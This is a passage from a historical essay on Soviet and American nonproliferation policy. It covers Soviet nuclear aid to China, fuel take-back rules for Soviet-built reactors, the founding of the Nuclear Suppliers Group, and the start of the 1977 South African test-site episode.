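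Nuti's argument about parity also needs some qualification, because the United States still had about three times as many intercontinental missiles as the Soviet Union when the two governments agreed on Article I in 1966. Nuti makes a stronger point that the United States had become vulnerable well before it lost its lead, and the crises over Berlin and Cuba had shown how dangerous that was. This explains why both governments wanted a stable arrangement in Europe, but it does not explain the timing very well, since Washington went on promoting the fleet for two years after the Cuban crisis. The project ended when Johnson lost interest, the Germans stopped expecting it and McNamara offered them a substitute.

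Coe and Vaynman make a stronger case about what the superpowers needed from each other. The Soviet Union had no hold over West Germany, so it could only ask the United States to police that country, in written terms that a later president could not easily reinterpret. If each superpower had been content to manage its own allies, Moscow could have left the proposed NATO nuclear fleet to American discretion and trusted the American veto over its use. Instead, it held up the treaty until Washington promised not to share nuclear weapons with anyone.

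## Soviet fuel rules and Moscow's hold over its clients

In the treaty talks, the Soviet Union insisted that Washington keep nuclear weapons out of West German hands. Less than a decade earlier, in October 1957, it had promised China, its largest ally, help with uranium enrichment, plutonium reprocessing, warhead design and missiles.

### Aid to China, 1954–1960

Historians have usually attributed this aid to Nikita Khrushchev's faith in world revolution and the strength of the alliance. Shen and Xia (2012), in *Between Aid and Restriction*, use Chinese archives and interviews with participants to argue that he gave it mainly in return for political support.

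Khrushchev wanted Mao Zedong's backing in the power struggle that followed Stalin's death, and in October 1954 he agreed to help China with peaceful nuclear energy. Soviet specialists helped build a research reactor and a cyclotron (a machine that accelerates particles for experiments), looked for uranium and trained Chinese scientists. Mao intended from the outset to use this help for a weapons programme. Chinese officials repeatedly told Soviet officials that they wanted to learn how to make bomb material, but received no answer.

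Moscow was also cautious about giving China missiles, because in 1956 and early 1957 it was proposing an international ban on nuclear tests, and arming China would have undercut the proposal. In March 1957 it offered China only five teachers, university places for 50 students and two sample missiles based on the German V-2.

In June 1957 Khrushchev's opponents in the leadership nearly removed him. He defeated them, and in early July he sent a senior colleague, Anastas Mikoyan, to learn Mao's position. Mao supported him. Within three weeks the chief Soviet adviser in Beijing told the Chinese that Moscow would now help with advanced weapons, and the two governments signed the agreement on 15 October. Shen and Xia infer from this sequence that Khrushchev made the decision himself, in return for Mao's support.

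Khrushchev's gratitude lasted about a year. In the summer of 1958 China shelled Jinmen, an island off Taiwan, without consulting Moscow, and he began to think Mao too belligerent to have nuclear weapons. The Chinese also failed to hand over a captured American Sidewinder missile. In June 1959 Moscow broke its promise to send a teaching model of an atomic bomb, and by August 1960 the last Soviet nuclear advisers had gone home. Soviet foreign ministry officials then compiled examples of Chinese remarks about the usefulness of nuclear war, according to the Wilson Center. As early as 1955 the Chinese ambassador had told a Soviet diplomat that Mao thought China could lose 100 million or more people in an American nuclear attack and still assert its rights.

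The withdrawal came too late to stop the Chinese programme. The former head of China's Institute of Physics recalled that it had about 60 nuclear physicists when the leading Soviet scientist arrived in May 1957 and 6,000 when he left in November 1959. Many projects stalled without Soviet equipment and designs, but Shen and Xia conclude that the break only slowed the programme and may have strengthened Mao's determination to finish it.

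In *The Soviet Union and Nuclear Proliferation* (1985), William Potter, an American specialist on Soviet nuclear policy, dates Moscow's strict export rules to 1958 and notes that the crisis over Taiwan sharpened Soviet fears of a Chinese bomb. The rules look like a response to what had gone wrong in China. A supplier cannot take back what it has taught several thousand scientists, but it can refuse to sell the most sensitive plants and can collect the used fuel.

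### How the export model worked

Under the later model, a customer got electricity from a Soviet reactor but had no plant of its own for making bomb material. In a typical case it worked like this:

1. The Soviet Union sold a light-water reactor, which uses ordinary water as its coolant and needs enriched uranium. The usual model was the VVER-440, with an output of about 440 megawatts.
2. Soviet plants enriched the uranium and made the fuel. The customer had no enrichment plant, so it needed regular deliveries from the Soviet Union.
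3. The operator periodically shut the reactor down and replaced about a third of the fuel. Inspectors can watch a shutdown, which makes it hard to remove fuel secretly.
4. The used fuel cooled in a pool beside the reactor, normally for two years.
5. Trains carried it to the Soviet Union, where a plant called Mayak, in the Urals, separated the plutonium. The customer had no reprocessing plant.

*Difficult Legacy* (Cochran, Bowling and Powers, 1996) reports that a VVER-440 running at 70 percent of capacity discharges about 12.3 tonnes of used fuel a year, with about 9 kilograms of plutonium in each tonne. That makes about 111 kilograms of plutonium a year, or almost 14 bombs' worth by the IAEA's measure, which sets a "significant quantity" at 8 kilograms.

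| Used fuel held by the customer | Fuel | Plutonium | Significant quantities |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year's discharge | 12.3 tonnes | 111 kg | 14 |
| Two years' discharge, cooling in the pool | 24.6 tonnes | 221 kg | 28 |
| Ten years' discharge, with no shipments | 123 tonnes | 1,107 kg | 138 |

Take-back therefore limited the customer's stock of plutonium without eliminating it. A government that seized the fuel in its cooling pool would have had enough plutonium for more than two dozen bombs, and would have needed only a crude reprocessing plant, which might take a few months to build. The Soviet Union could meanwhile have stopped deliveries of fresh fuel, but a government willing to lose its power station would have had time to act.

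The choice of reactor mattered as much as the fuel rules. A country with its own uranium mines can fuel a reactor that runs on natural uranium without buying enrichment. Czechoslovakia had such mines and in the 1950s began work on a natural-uranium reactor, the A-1 at Bohunice. According to *Soviet Energy Technologies*, a study of Soviet research policy, Moscow had promised assistance, and Soviet institutes prepared the technical design. The builders hoped to finish by 1960, then by 1968, but the plant did not start until December 1972. By then Czechoslovakia had already ordered Soviet light-water reactors.

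One Western analyst suggested that Moscow had in effect blocked the project by withholding promised help. *Soviet Energy Technologies* finds it reasonable to suppose that the Czechs wanted independence from Soviet enrichment and that Moscow was ambivalent. A successful Czech design would have competed with Soviet reactors in Eastern Europe and let the Czechs use their uranium without first sending it to the Soviet Union. But a Czech official wrote that the Soviet side had proposed the project, and first-of-a-kind reactors often run late, so deliberate obstruction is plausible but unproved.

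### The terms for Eastern Europe and Finland

Cochran and colleagues describe broadly similar arrangements in four countries.

| Country | Arrangement in the Soviet period | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Bulgaria | The Soviet Union reprocessed the fuel free of charge | Expired in 1990 |
| Hungary | Take-back, based on a 1966 nuclear cooperation agreement | Gave way to a new contract with Russia in 1994 |
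| Czechoslovakia | Official take-back agreements | Ended as the Soviet Union and then Czechoslovakia broke up |
| Finland | A reprocessing contract, renegotiated every five years | Russia took it over, and it was due to expire in 1996 |

The Soviet Union covered the cost of reprocessing Bulgaria's spent fuel. After the Soviet collapse, Russia wanted payment, and by 1995 it was receiving $10 million for each Hungarian shipment. Bulgaria had to store its own spent fuel once the agreement expired, and its pools were soon close to full.

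Finland was neutral and had alternatives, since it also bought reactors from Sweden, but it accepted much the same terms for its two Soviet reactors. Between 1981 and the end of 1994 it sent thirteen shipments of spent fuel, totalling 280 tonnes, to Mayak. At 9 kilograms a tonne, the fuel contained about 2.5 tonnes of plutonium, or some 315 significant quantities, and the contract did not require Moscow to return any of it.

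The Finns had little reason to object to returning their used fuel. A law of the 1970s required Finland to send its nuclear waste abroad, and the government held that the country that supplied the fuel should take it back. Used fuel is expensive and unpopular to store, so a take-back rule helps the customer as well as restricting it, which makes the supplier's leverage easier to maintain.

The system was under strain before the Soviet Union collapsed. By 1983 the trade press had reported that East European plants were adding storage for spent fuel because Soviet reprocessing had fallen behind. Mayak could reprocess fuel from the VVER-440 but not from its larger successor, the VVER-1000, and Moscow never finished the plant it had planned for that fuel.

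In December 1991 a new Russian law banned imports of nuclear waste for storage or disposal. The atomic energy ministry argued that used fuel was not waste and continued to take some for reprocessing. By 2001 taking back fuel was chiefly a way to make money. Bunn explains in *Russian Import of Foreign Spent Fuel* that Russia lifted the ban that year, when the ministry hoped to earn $21 billion by importing 20,000 tonnes of fuel over ten years.

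### Romania

Romania wanted nuclear technology on its own terms. Gheorghe uses Romanian, Western and other archives to trace its purchases. In the 1950s Moscow gave Romania a research reactor for training but was slow to offer power reactors, because it preferred to build them in the bloc's more industrialized countries. Romania turned to the West and in 1966 obtained a small British research assembly by setting British and French suppliers against each other.

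By 1967 their plans included power stations and a reprocessing plant. In March that year the Romanian prime minister, Ion Gheorghe Maurer, told Soviet leaders that his country did not intend to build nuclear weapons because it lacked the ability. "If it could, it probably would," he added. The next month the party leader, Nicolae Ceaușescu, told an Israeli communist that Romania had thought about building a bomb with Israel.

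In December 1967 Moscow offered to sell Romania a light-water power reactor if it bought Soviet fuel and returned the used fuel. These terms were close to standard, and Gheorghe interprets the offer as an attempt to control Romania's programme. Ceaușescu had better offers. Canada, Italy, Sweden, the United States and West Germany were willing to discuss power stations, and the Canadian terms were so generous that the head of Canada's nuclear company asked, "Are we that desperate?!" Romania eventually ordered five Canadian reactors, which run on natural uranium and produce more plutonium than light-water reactors do.

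It bought other equipment in the West too:

- In 1974 an American company sold it a research reactor after competing with French suppliers.
- In 1978 a French company sold it hot cells, shielded chambers in which operators can extract plutonium from used fuel. The French price was lower than the American one, and the inspections were less intrusive.

Romania belonged to the NPT throughout. In 1975 Ceaușescu told a foreign visitor that the treaty had solved nothing and that Romania would produce nuclear weapons if it became able and chose to, "with or without the treaty". In 1983 he ordered scientists to extract plutonium in the French hot cells, and in 1985 they succeeded on a small scale. When he fell in December 1989, Romania was still far from a bomb, the Canadian reactors were unfinished, and Western exporters had become much stricter.

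Moscow was willing to restrain Romania but had little leverage over it. Romania had no Soviet power station, so Moscow had no fuel deliveries to cut off, and the West sold every sensitive item that Moscow would not supply freely. US nuclear exports to Romania weakened Moscow's leverage further. Each superpower could police its allies more easily if the other refused to supply them.

### Research reactors

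The rules for power stations did not cover the research reactors that the Soviet Union built abroad in large numbers in the 1960s and 1970s. Aleksey Lebedev, an official of the Russian company that handles foreign used fuel, admits in *Return to the Russian Federation of Irradiated Fuel Assemblies* that Moscow decided to build them mainly for political reasons. Many went to developing countries with unstable governments, and he concedes that this did not help nonproliferation.

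Their fuel was also much closer to bomb material, containing between 36 and 90 percent uranium-235. The Soviet Union did not normally take this fuel back, so it accumulated beside the reactors. One customer, Iraq, ran a secret weapons programme, and the used fuel in Baghdad was not flown out until 1993, under a UN Security Council resolution.

In the early 1970s Moscow decided to convert the foreign reactors to less enriched fuel, but the work was still incomplete when the Soviet Union broke up. This suggests that Soviet officials recognized the danger but gave it a low priority. They may have worried less about research reactors because these produce much less plutonium than power stations, but that doesn't explain why they left weapons-grade uranium behind.

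### Customers outside the European bloc

Two years after India's 1974 nuclear explosion, the Soviet Union agreed to sell India 200 tonnes of heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen and allows a reactor to run on natural uranium. India needed about 230 tonnes to start the second reactor at its Rajasthan power station. According to the most detailed published account, cited in Potter's 1985 article, Moscow shipped 55 tonnes in 1976 and contracted for the rest only after India signed a safeguards agreement with the IAEA in November 1977.

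The United States and Canada had pressed Moscow over the sale of heavy water to India. The safeguards talks dealt with "pursuit", which meant inspecting any plant that used the water or its products, and "perpetuity", which meant continuing inspections after the water was gone. The agreement still had a gap, because inspections began only once Soviet water entered the Rajasthan reactor. India expected to make much of its own heavy water and may have hoped to keep the Soviet supply in reserve. An American participant in the discussions said that Soviet officials had at first not noticed the ways around the safeguards.

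Moscow accepted the principle of full-scope safeguards but would not make them a condition of sale as long as other exporters did not. In 1979 the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, offered India another 200 tonnes and a large power station. India was too valuable a partner to lose, though Moscow did demand safeguards on what it sold.

Libya was already a party to the NPT when the Soviet Union began building it a nuclear research centre with a small reactor under a 1975 agreement. Libya did not complete its safeguards agreement with the IAEA until 1980, well after the treaty's deadline, though many other members were also late. When American scientists criticized the Soviet deals, the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency replied in 1978 that the treaty allowed such sales and that Moscow had promised to follow the exporters' guidelines. Libya and the Soviet Union also discussed a power station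 for years, and the talks were still under way in October 1984.

The Soviet Union began building two VVER-440 reactors in Cuba, which had not joined the NPT. Moscow required IAEA safeguards on the power station, but it remained unclear whether Cuba would have to return the used fuel. American officials repeatedly asked for an assurance that it would, but Soviet officials would say only that taking fuel back was their general policy. One option under discussion was to leave the fuel in Cuba for longer than the usual two years. Cuba relied on Soviet aid in so many ways that Moscow hardly needed the reactors for more leverage, so it is odd that Soviet officials would not give a firm answer.

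Argentina, which was not a Soviet client, refused full-scope safeguards, and from March 1980 American law barred nuclear exports to countries that refused them. By April the Soviet news agency was reporting a first step towards nuclear cooperation with Argentina, which later bought Soviet enrichment services and heavy water. One Argentine newspaper reported that five tonnes of Soviet heavy water were already in the country in January 1981, nine months before the safeguards agreement for it took effect. Soviet writers criticized Brazil's nuclear programme, which had West German help, but rarely mentioned Argentina's.

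Potter (2009) recalls warning that Soviet exports could become less prudent if economic motives began to outweigh nonproliferation. The Argentine sales already suggest such a shift.

Moscow was also discussing power stations with North Korea in the mid-1970s, according to Gheorghe, but North Korea never got one. When its weapons programme caused an international crisis in the 1990s, Russia had no means of influencing Pyongyang. The Nautilus Institute's *Russia's Nonproliferation Policy and the Situation in East Asia* reports that Russian leaders accepted their helplessness and left the negotiations to the United States.

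### Nonproliferation or control

RAND's 1979 study *Soviet nuclear energy* describes Soviet policies as designed to keep electricity production separate from weapons production. In his article, Potter mostly agrees. He accepts that Moscow often just wanted to keep the bomb from old enemies, but argues that its efforts were too broad and consistent for this to be the whole explanation. Toby Gati, whose work Potter disputes, thought Soviet practice was much weaker than Soviet declarations.

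On the other reading, Moscow wanted its customers to be dependent and used nonproliferation as a respectable justification. The supply of fresh fuel fits this reading well, because a government that relies on one supplier for much of its electricity has to be careful about offending that supplier, whether or not it wants a bomb.

Take-back of used fuel is harder to explain as a way to gain leverage. The customer already depended on Soviet fuel deliveries, so removing the used fuel added little leverage, and Moscow had to reprocess it and deal with the waste. *Soviet Energy Technologies* treats take-back as perhaps the best clue that Soviet leaders saw the spread of plutonium as a security problem. Moscow may also have had an economic motive. Soviet planners wanted to build many breeder reactors, which produce more fuel than they use but need a large initial stock of plutonium or similar material,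 and foreign used fuel would have added to that stock. However, this seems unlikely to have been the main reason for take-back.

Nonproliferation is therefore a convincing explanation of the Soviet fuel rules for power reactors but a weak one for research reactors, where Moscow left more dangerous material with less reliable governments. In Eastern Europe, preventing proliferation and controlling clients usually called for the same policy, so Soviet leaders rarely had to choose between them. Elsewhere, they had to weigh the risk of proliferation against influence or export earnings, and they tended to settle for safeguards on only the item they were selling.

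Soviet restraint also began before any agreement with Washington, and the fuel rules protected Soviet interests regardless of what the United States did with its own allies. Both points support the policing view and weaken Coe and Vaynman's argument that each superpower needed a promise from the other.

But the policing was least effective against the Soviet treaty allies that considered nuclear weapons. None of the three (China, Romania and North Korea) ever ran a power station on Soviet fuel. Bulgaria, Hungary and Czechoslovakia did, and they showed little sign of wanting a bomb. They may have been uninterested anyway, or they may have known that Moscow would never allow it, and it is impossible to tell which from the fuel rules alone. Romania did want the option of a bomb, and it avoided dependence on Moscow by buying from Canada, France and the United States.

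## Bringing other nuclear exporters into line

Romania got around Soviet fuel rules by buying in the West. Similarly, a government that could not get a reprocessing plant from the United States or the Soviet Union could ask France or West Germany. To prevent this, the superpowers needed the other exporters to sell under the same conditions, most importantly France, which had refused to sign the NPT.

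### How India got its plutonium

India made the plutonium for its nuclear explosion of 18 May 1974 with technology that other countries had supplied for peaceful use. The plutonium came from CIRUS, a research reactor that Canada provided under a deal completed in 1956. The United States supplied 10 tons of heavy water for the reactor, and an American firm, Vitro International, helped design the plant where India separated the plutonium from the used fuel. The firm apparently needed no export licence. Stewart (2025) notes in *Finally a functional regime* that CIRUS came without international safeguards, partly because the governments had agreed on the sale before the IAEA existed.

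Gheorghe shows that India got such good terms because Homi Bhabha, who ran its nuclear programme, made sure suppliers knew about one another. In July 1955, while Washington was arranging to set up another research reactor near Bombay, he accepted an invitation to Moscow, and Indian officials would neither confirm nor deny that a Soviet deal had followed. India used a similar tactic with Western allies. France had agreed in 1951 to study and then build a reactor over five years, under French authority. India told the other Western suppliers enough about this to worry the British, who in 1955 handed over the design of a better reactor and gave India more control over it.

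Each superpower wanted to sell nuclear technology to India partly because it feared the other would be less careful. Their rivalry thus helped India acquire technology that neither wanted used for a bomb.

Exporters had tried to coordinate before. In the 1960s the United States brought Western suppliers together after India began looking for a power reactor, but France insisted on judging each sale separately. In 1971 a group of NPT members formed the Zangger Committee, which drew up a "trigger list" of exports that required IAEA safeguards. The list covered equipment and materials but not know-how, and France did not belong to the committee.

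American officials warned in a March 1974 report that other suppliers might ignore the trigger list if they expected France to undercut them. The report also proposed talks on enrichment and reprocessing technology. India's nuclear test two months later got the secretary of state, Henry Kissinger, interested in the problem.

### Kissinger's small meeting

Kissinger had been dismissive of the NPT under President Nixon. In June 1974 he admitted to Canada's foreign minister that American safeguards on India had been "lousy", according to the National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014). A paper written for him the next month argued that the spread of nuclear weapons would make war more likely and reduce American influence, because countries with the bomb would feel more independent. The collusion account attributes this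 concern about influence to the superpowers.

At a staff meeting on 2 August, Kissinger agreed to act, though not alone. He said that any new nuclear country would threaten fifty others before it threatened the United States, and that he did not want Americans "charging around the world, like Don Quixote". He wanted to approach Moscow and talk quietly to the French. His advisers offered him either a large, well-publicized conference or a discreet meeting of the most advanced nuclear exporters. He chose the meeting, probably because a small group could agree more easily.

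On 17 October the State Department cabled its embassy in Moscow about the project. The American proposal had five points:

- Exporters would supply states without nuclear weapons only for peaceful uses, and would not allow them "peaceful" nuclear explosives.
- IAEA safeguards would cover what they supplied and any nuclear material that the buyer made with it.
- They would show special restraint over enrichment and reprocessing, for instance by requiring full-scope safeguards or multinational ownership of the plants.
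- Buyers would have to protect nuclear material and plants physically.
- Stricter conditions would apply where a sale might add to the risk of conflict or instability.

Kissinger's advisers wondered how Moscow would feel about being the only communist government in a group of American allies. They were ready to promise that Soviet allies could join later. By 21 December the Soviet Union had agreed to attend, as had Britain and Canada. West Germany would come only if all the key suppliers did, which meant that France had to come too. Japan had not replied.

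### France's price

French officials did not want to join what looked like a cartel of nuclear "haves". They feared the other exporters would outvote them and then portray France as irresponsible if it refused to go along. They also thought it politically dangerous to single out unstable regions for stricter treatment.

Washington had some leverage over France, whose civilian nuclear programme depended on American highly enriched uranium. France also had its own reasons to cooperate, since more nuclear powers would reduce the value of its arsenal and more enrichment plants would compete with those it was building. President Gerald Ford raised the matter with President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing in Martinique in December 1974. Giscard was already more worried about proliferation than the Americans realized.

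On 18 April 1975, Kissinger gave the French foreign minister, Jean Sauvagnargues, the three assurances he had asked for: the group would decide everything by consensus, its decisions would not apply to contracts already signed, and its meetings would be informal and confidential. Seven governments met in London a week later.

These were large concessions. Consensus gave France a veto, and the promise about existing contracts meant the group could not interfere with its planned reprocessing plant for Pakistan. When French officials predicted that the result would be the least common denominator, George Vest, the American official who handled the talks, replied that this was "the nature of such activities". The American documents show some pressure but much more reassurance, and no sign that Moscow helped persuade France. Gheorghe, however, writes that France and West Germany joined under pressure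 from Washington and Moscow.

### What the seven agreed

The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, West Germany, Canada and Japan founded what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. They met four times in 1975 and completed the group's guidelines that November.

| Issue | What the exporters accepted | What they could not agree on |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Buyers must promise not to make nuclear explosives | |
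| Safeguards | IAEA safeguards on everything on the trigger list | Safeguards on all the buyer's other plants |
| Enrichment and reprocessing | "Restraint" in sales, and no enrichment above 20 percent in a supplied plant without the supplier's consent | A ban on sales, or compulsory supplier involvement in running the plants |
| Know-how | The list now included technology, such as what an operator needs to run a centrifuge plant | Controls on dual-use goods, which also have ordinary industrial uses |
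| Resale | Buyers need assurances before passing items on | |
| Difficult cases | Exporters would consult one another | Permanent working arrangements |

The argument over safeguards took up most of the talks. Full-scope safeguards would also have covered any plant the buyer built for itself. In August 1975 Britain explored a compromise it called "contamination", under which a home-built plant would be inspected once it handled safeguarded material. A country could still have avoided inspection by feeding the plant only material from a reactor it had built itself.

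France, which had rejected the NPT, objected that full-scope safeguards would impose the treaty's obligations on countries that had also rejected it. Before the September meeting, Britain counted four of the seven governments in favor of full-scope safeguards and two more that would accept them if France did. Kissinger's original proposal had included much the same idea, but he would not isolate France over it. Canada, the strongest supporter, gave way.

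The guidelines applied only to exports to states without nuclear weapons. Stewart, using British archives, found that one of Britain's stated aims was to leave its position as a nuclear-weapon state unaffected. The nuclear powers thus extended their exemption under the NPT to trade.

Vest told Kissinger that the guidelines closed many loopholes but would not stop a country from developing nuclear weapons by itself. They were also not legally binding, and each government applied them through its own export laws.

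During 1976 and 1977 eight more countries joined: Belgium, Czechoslovakia, East Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Sweden and Switzerland. The United States and the Soviet Union found it easier to write rules together than to talk about particular countries. Washington hesitated to invite Brazil, for example, partly because it did not want the Soviet Union to hear its discussions with a South American government.

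### The British–Soviet proposal

After Jimmy Carter became president in January 1977, American diplomats began to lobby for the full-scope safeguards that Kissinger had let drop. At the London meeting of 28–29 April, Britain and the Soviet Union jointly proposed amending the guidelines to require them. Most delegations except the French supported the draft, according to a summary of the British record, *Pages 11-12 from FCO 66912*. The National Security Archive lists West Germany as an opponent too. The London meeting was the third in a row at which the group failed to agree on changes.

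France talked of withdrawing or opposing further meetings, arguing that the group had achieved its purpose. The Americans persuaded France to stay. On 20–21 September the fifteen members agreed to publish the guidelines, partly to answer complaints from developing countries about a secret cartel. The IAEA released them in February 1978.

The Soviet government drafted export rules with one NATO member and another NATO member blocked them, which does not fit the usual picture of the Cold War. Bidgood writes that Moscow regularly sided with the supporters of strict controls in London, and that it joined forces with Washington more often than France, West Germany and Japan did.

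Commercial interests partly explain Moscow's position. The Soviet Union was not yet a major nuclear exporter, and its fuel rules for power reactors were already stricter than the guidelines. French and West German firms were competing for orders and had more to lose. The Soviet proposal may also have carried little risk, since everyone knew that France would refuse.

Soviet behaviour after 1977 supports this more sceptical reading. Strulak (1993), in *The Nuclear Suppliers Group*, lists the countries that unilaterally required full-scope safeguards: Canada in 1976, Australia and Sweden in 1977, and the United States, Poland and Czechoslovakia in 1978. The Soviet Union is not on the list, and its 1979 offer to India did not require such safeguards. The Soviet proposal could still have been sincere, because an exporter that adopts a strict rule alone loses sales to those that do not, and the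 main purpose of a supplier cartel is to prevent that loss.

Strulak, a Polish diplomat who attended the London meetings in the 1970s and chaired the group in 1992, remembers their "rather frigid formality."

### Talks that outlasted Afghanistan

The two governments also discussed proliferation bilaterally, and these talks continued after Soviet troops entered Afghanistan in December 1979. Their exchanges on reactor safety stopped after the invasion and did not resume until after the 1985 summit between Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev, according to *Melting Ice*, a history page of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Reactor safety is hardly a controversial subject, so the contrast suggests that both governments put an unusually high value on nonproliferation.

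During an IAEA board meeting in February 1981, Soviet officials gave the new Reagan administration detailed proposals on treaty membership, export controls and the agency itself, and later complained that it was slow to respond. A State Department cable of December 1981, in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library's *Nuclear* folder on the Soviet Union, describes the Soviets as mostly "strong supporters" of restraint by exporters. They had rejected developing countries' demands for free access to nuclear technology and resisted efforts to make the IAEA put technology transfer ahead of inspections.

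In October 1982 the United States proposed a two- or three-day meeting that December, with working groups on safeguards, the trigger list and dual-use goods. It became the first of a series. A November 1984 newspaper report in the New Zealand archive Papers Past describes the forthcoming Moscow round as the fourth. The Los Angeles Times' *Non-Proliferation Treaty Talks End on Successful Note* reports that in spring 1985 the two delegations spent four days in Helsinki trying to "harmonize if possible" their positions before the NPT's review conference.

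Bidgood writes that the two countries held high-level consultations every six months during much of the Carter and Reagan presidencies. However, the four rounds between December 1982 and November 1984 were closer to eight months apart on average, and according to the cable, the 1981 contacts took place on the fringes of IAEA meetings. The talks clearly survived the worst years of the 1980s, but they may have been less regular at first than Bidgood suggests.

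The talks also went more easily on general rules than on particular countries, where each side wanted to discuss the other's friends. In the cable, Washington complained that Moscow was not pressing India to give up its nuclear option, could push Cuba harder to join the Latin American nuclear-free zone, and was Libya's main nuclear supplier. Washington also told the American ambassador to expect Soviet questions about Israel, South Africa and Pakistan.

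### Gheorghe's theory of the nuclear market

Gheorghe offers a general theory of when great powers can close such a market. In this theory, buyers want nuclear weapons or the ability to build them quickly, suppliers want market share, and the great powers, which Gheorghe calls thwarters, want to stop sales that could lead to a bomb.

When several suppliers compete, a buyer can play them off against one another. They lower their prices, offer reactors that produce more plutonium, and relax their conditions, because the strictest seller is likely to lose the order. This happens even if the buyer negotiates with only one of them, since that supplier knows that others are available. The number of ways to choose r bidders from n suppliers is

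n! ÷ (r! × (n − r)!)

A buyer with ten possible suppliers can pair them as rival bidders in 45 ways, but in only 3 ways if seven of them stop selling. This count illustrates how sharply a buyer's options shrink when suppliers withdraw, but it is a poor measure of bargaining power, because a buyer that wants a reprocessing plant needs only one lenient seller.

A cartel ends this competition by requiring its members to sell on the same conditions, or not to sell certain items at all. Gheorghe considers it the best tool that great powers have, because a country can get around sanctions or replace a bombed plant as long as some supplier is willing to sell to it. But the great powers have to coordinate to set up a cartel, which becomes harder as their number grows and their rivalry intensifies.

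| Great powers | Rivalry | Predicted control of the market | Predicted spread of the bomb | New nuclear states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several | Intense | Very weak | Sharp rise | |
| Two | Intense | Weak | Steep growth | 1945–1974: seven |
| Several | Mild | Limited | Moderate rise | |
| Two | Mild | Strong | Slowdown | 1975–1990: two |
| One | None | Very strong | Levels off | 1991–2014: one, while South Africa disarmed |

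To test the theory, Gheorghe used documents from twenty archives and sources in eight languages to identify the suppliers of all 774 research reactors, 671 power reactors and 254 enrichment or reprocessing plants in the world from 1939 to 2014. The number of suppliers grew steadily until the mid-1970s. After the exporters' group formed, sales of enrichment and reprocessing plants fell steeply, and most later trade was in reactors under safeguards.

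The slowdown in new nuclear states after 1974 was smaller than it looks from the raw counts. The seven that emerged by 1974 include the United States and the Soviet Union, which their own cartel could not have stopped. Without them, five countries got the bomb in 30 years, or one every six years, compared with two in the 16 years from 1975 to 1990, or one every eight. Gheorghe can reply that far more countries were trying by then. Apart from existing nuclear states, she counts twelve between 1975 and 1980 that had or wanted nuclear weapons or the means to build them quickly. That reply is reasonable, but it depends on how many of the twelve would have succeeded in an open market.

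### The wrong years for a treaty

The NPT does not fit Gheorghe's periods very well. The superpowers had brought it into force by 1970, well within the years she classes as intense rivalry. The Zangger Committee, which the Soviet Union joined soon after the United States, also dates from then. Gheorghe says that relations had begun to improve by the late 1960s and that the treaty was an attempt to repair earlier failures. If so, the rivalry was easing several years before the date the theory gives for the change.

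A narrower version of the theory fits the evidence better. The NPT required safeguards on exports but did not ban the sale of reprocessing plants, so the superpowers still hadn't closed the market in 1974. But under the theory, intense rivals should find coordination difficult, and agreeing on who could have nuclear weapons in Germany was surely harder than agreeing on a list of equipment such as pumps and pipes.

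The later period is also a problem for Gheorghe's explanation. She classes all of 1975 to 1990 as mild rivalry, although it includes the invasion of Afghanistan and the tension of the early 1980s. She quotes the nuclear analyst Mark Hibbs, who writes that East–West quarrels never threatened the exporters' group. If the superpowers cooperated about as well in tense years as in calm ones, the intensity of their rivalry explains little. The number of great powers cannot explain the change either, since there were two throughout the Cold War.

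India's nuclear test is a simpler explanation for the timing. It showed both governments that a buyer could use civilian technology to build a nuclear explosive, at a time when more countries than ever were selling that technology. Moscow had learned a similar lesson from China fifteen years earlier. After India's test, the main obstacle was France, a Western ally that Washington should have been able to control fairly well under the theory of a world divided into two camps.

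Gheorghe credits the cartel with ending South Korea's purchase of a French reprocessing plant, but Kissinger had promised that the group's decisions would not affect existing deals. Direct American pressure stopped this one, and France agreed to withdraw if it was compensated. Romania also bought its plutonium equipment from a French company in 1978, the year the guidelines became public. The group made American pressure easier to justify, since France had now accepted the principle of restraint, but the United States still did much of the work of restraining exporters.

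### Thirteen years without a meeting

After September 1977, the full group did not meet again until March 1991. France said another meeting would revive developing countries' suspicion that exporters were ganging up on them. The Carter administration had become preoccupied with reprocessing and moved that debate to a separate international study of the nuclear fuel cycle. Joseph Nye, who ran its nonproliferation policy, later told Stewart that this had kicked the question of full-scope safeguards "into the long grass". Strulak mainly blames exporters that did not want to lose business because of stricter conditions.

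The Soviet Union, Britain and West Germany all wanted the Nuclear Suppliers Group to keep meeting, so superpower rivalry was not why the meetings stopped. By 1981 Moscow was suggesting that the group reconvene and extend its guidelines, but Washington and the main Western exporters refused because they too feared accusations of discrimination. The guidelines stayed in force, and twelve more countries adopted them while the group was not meeting.

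But nobody was updating the rules, and Pakistan took advantage. By 1976 Britain knew that Pakistan might be trying to buy inverters. Centrifuge plants need these devices to control the frequency of the electricity that runs their machines, but inverters also have ordinary industrial uses, so they were not on the trigger list. Britain brought them under export control in late 1978 and then approached eleven other countries one by one. According to Stewart, Pakistan had working centrifuges by 1978.

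Stewart thinks regular meetings would probably have produced controls on such goods sooner. That seems likely in general, but less so in the Pakistani case. British officials left the Soviet Union off their list of countries to approach because they worried that Moscow might exploit the affair to draw Pakistan closer. They might have been just as reluctant to discuss the affair in a group that included Soviet delegates.

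Pakistan's purchases also reveal a gap in Gheorghe's evidence that the cartel was "highly effective", because her data cover sales of whole plants but not components. The exporters largely stopped selling enrichment and reprocessing plants to new customers, which was a real achievement, but Pakistan assembled an enrichment plant from stolen designs and parts that it bought separately.

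## South Africa's test site in the Kalahari, 1977

South Africa's test site in the Kalahari Desert required the two governments to act immediately against a particular country, which writing export rules had not. The superpowers were backing opposite sides in southern Africa. To prevent a test, Moscow had to share what it knew with its rival, and Washington had to threaten a government whose help it needed with other problems in the region.

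South Africa had not signed the NPT and was enriching uranium in a pilot plant at Valindaba, near Pretoria. The first stages of the plant started up in 1974, and the government refused to let the IAEA inspect them.

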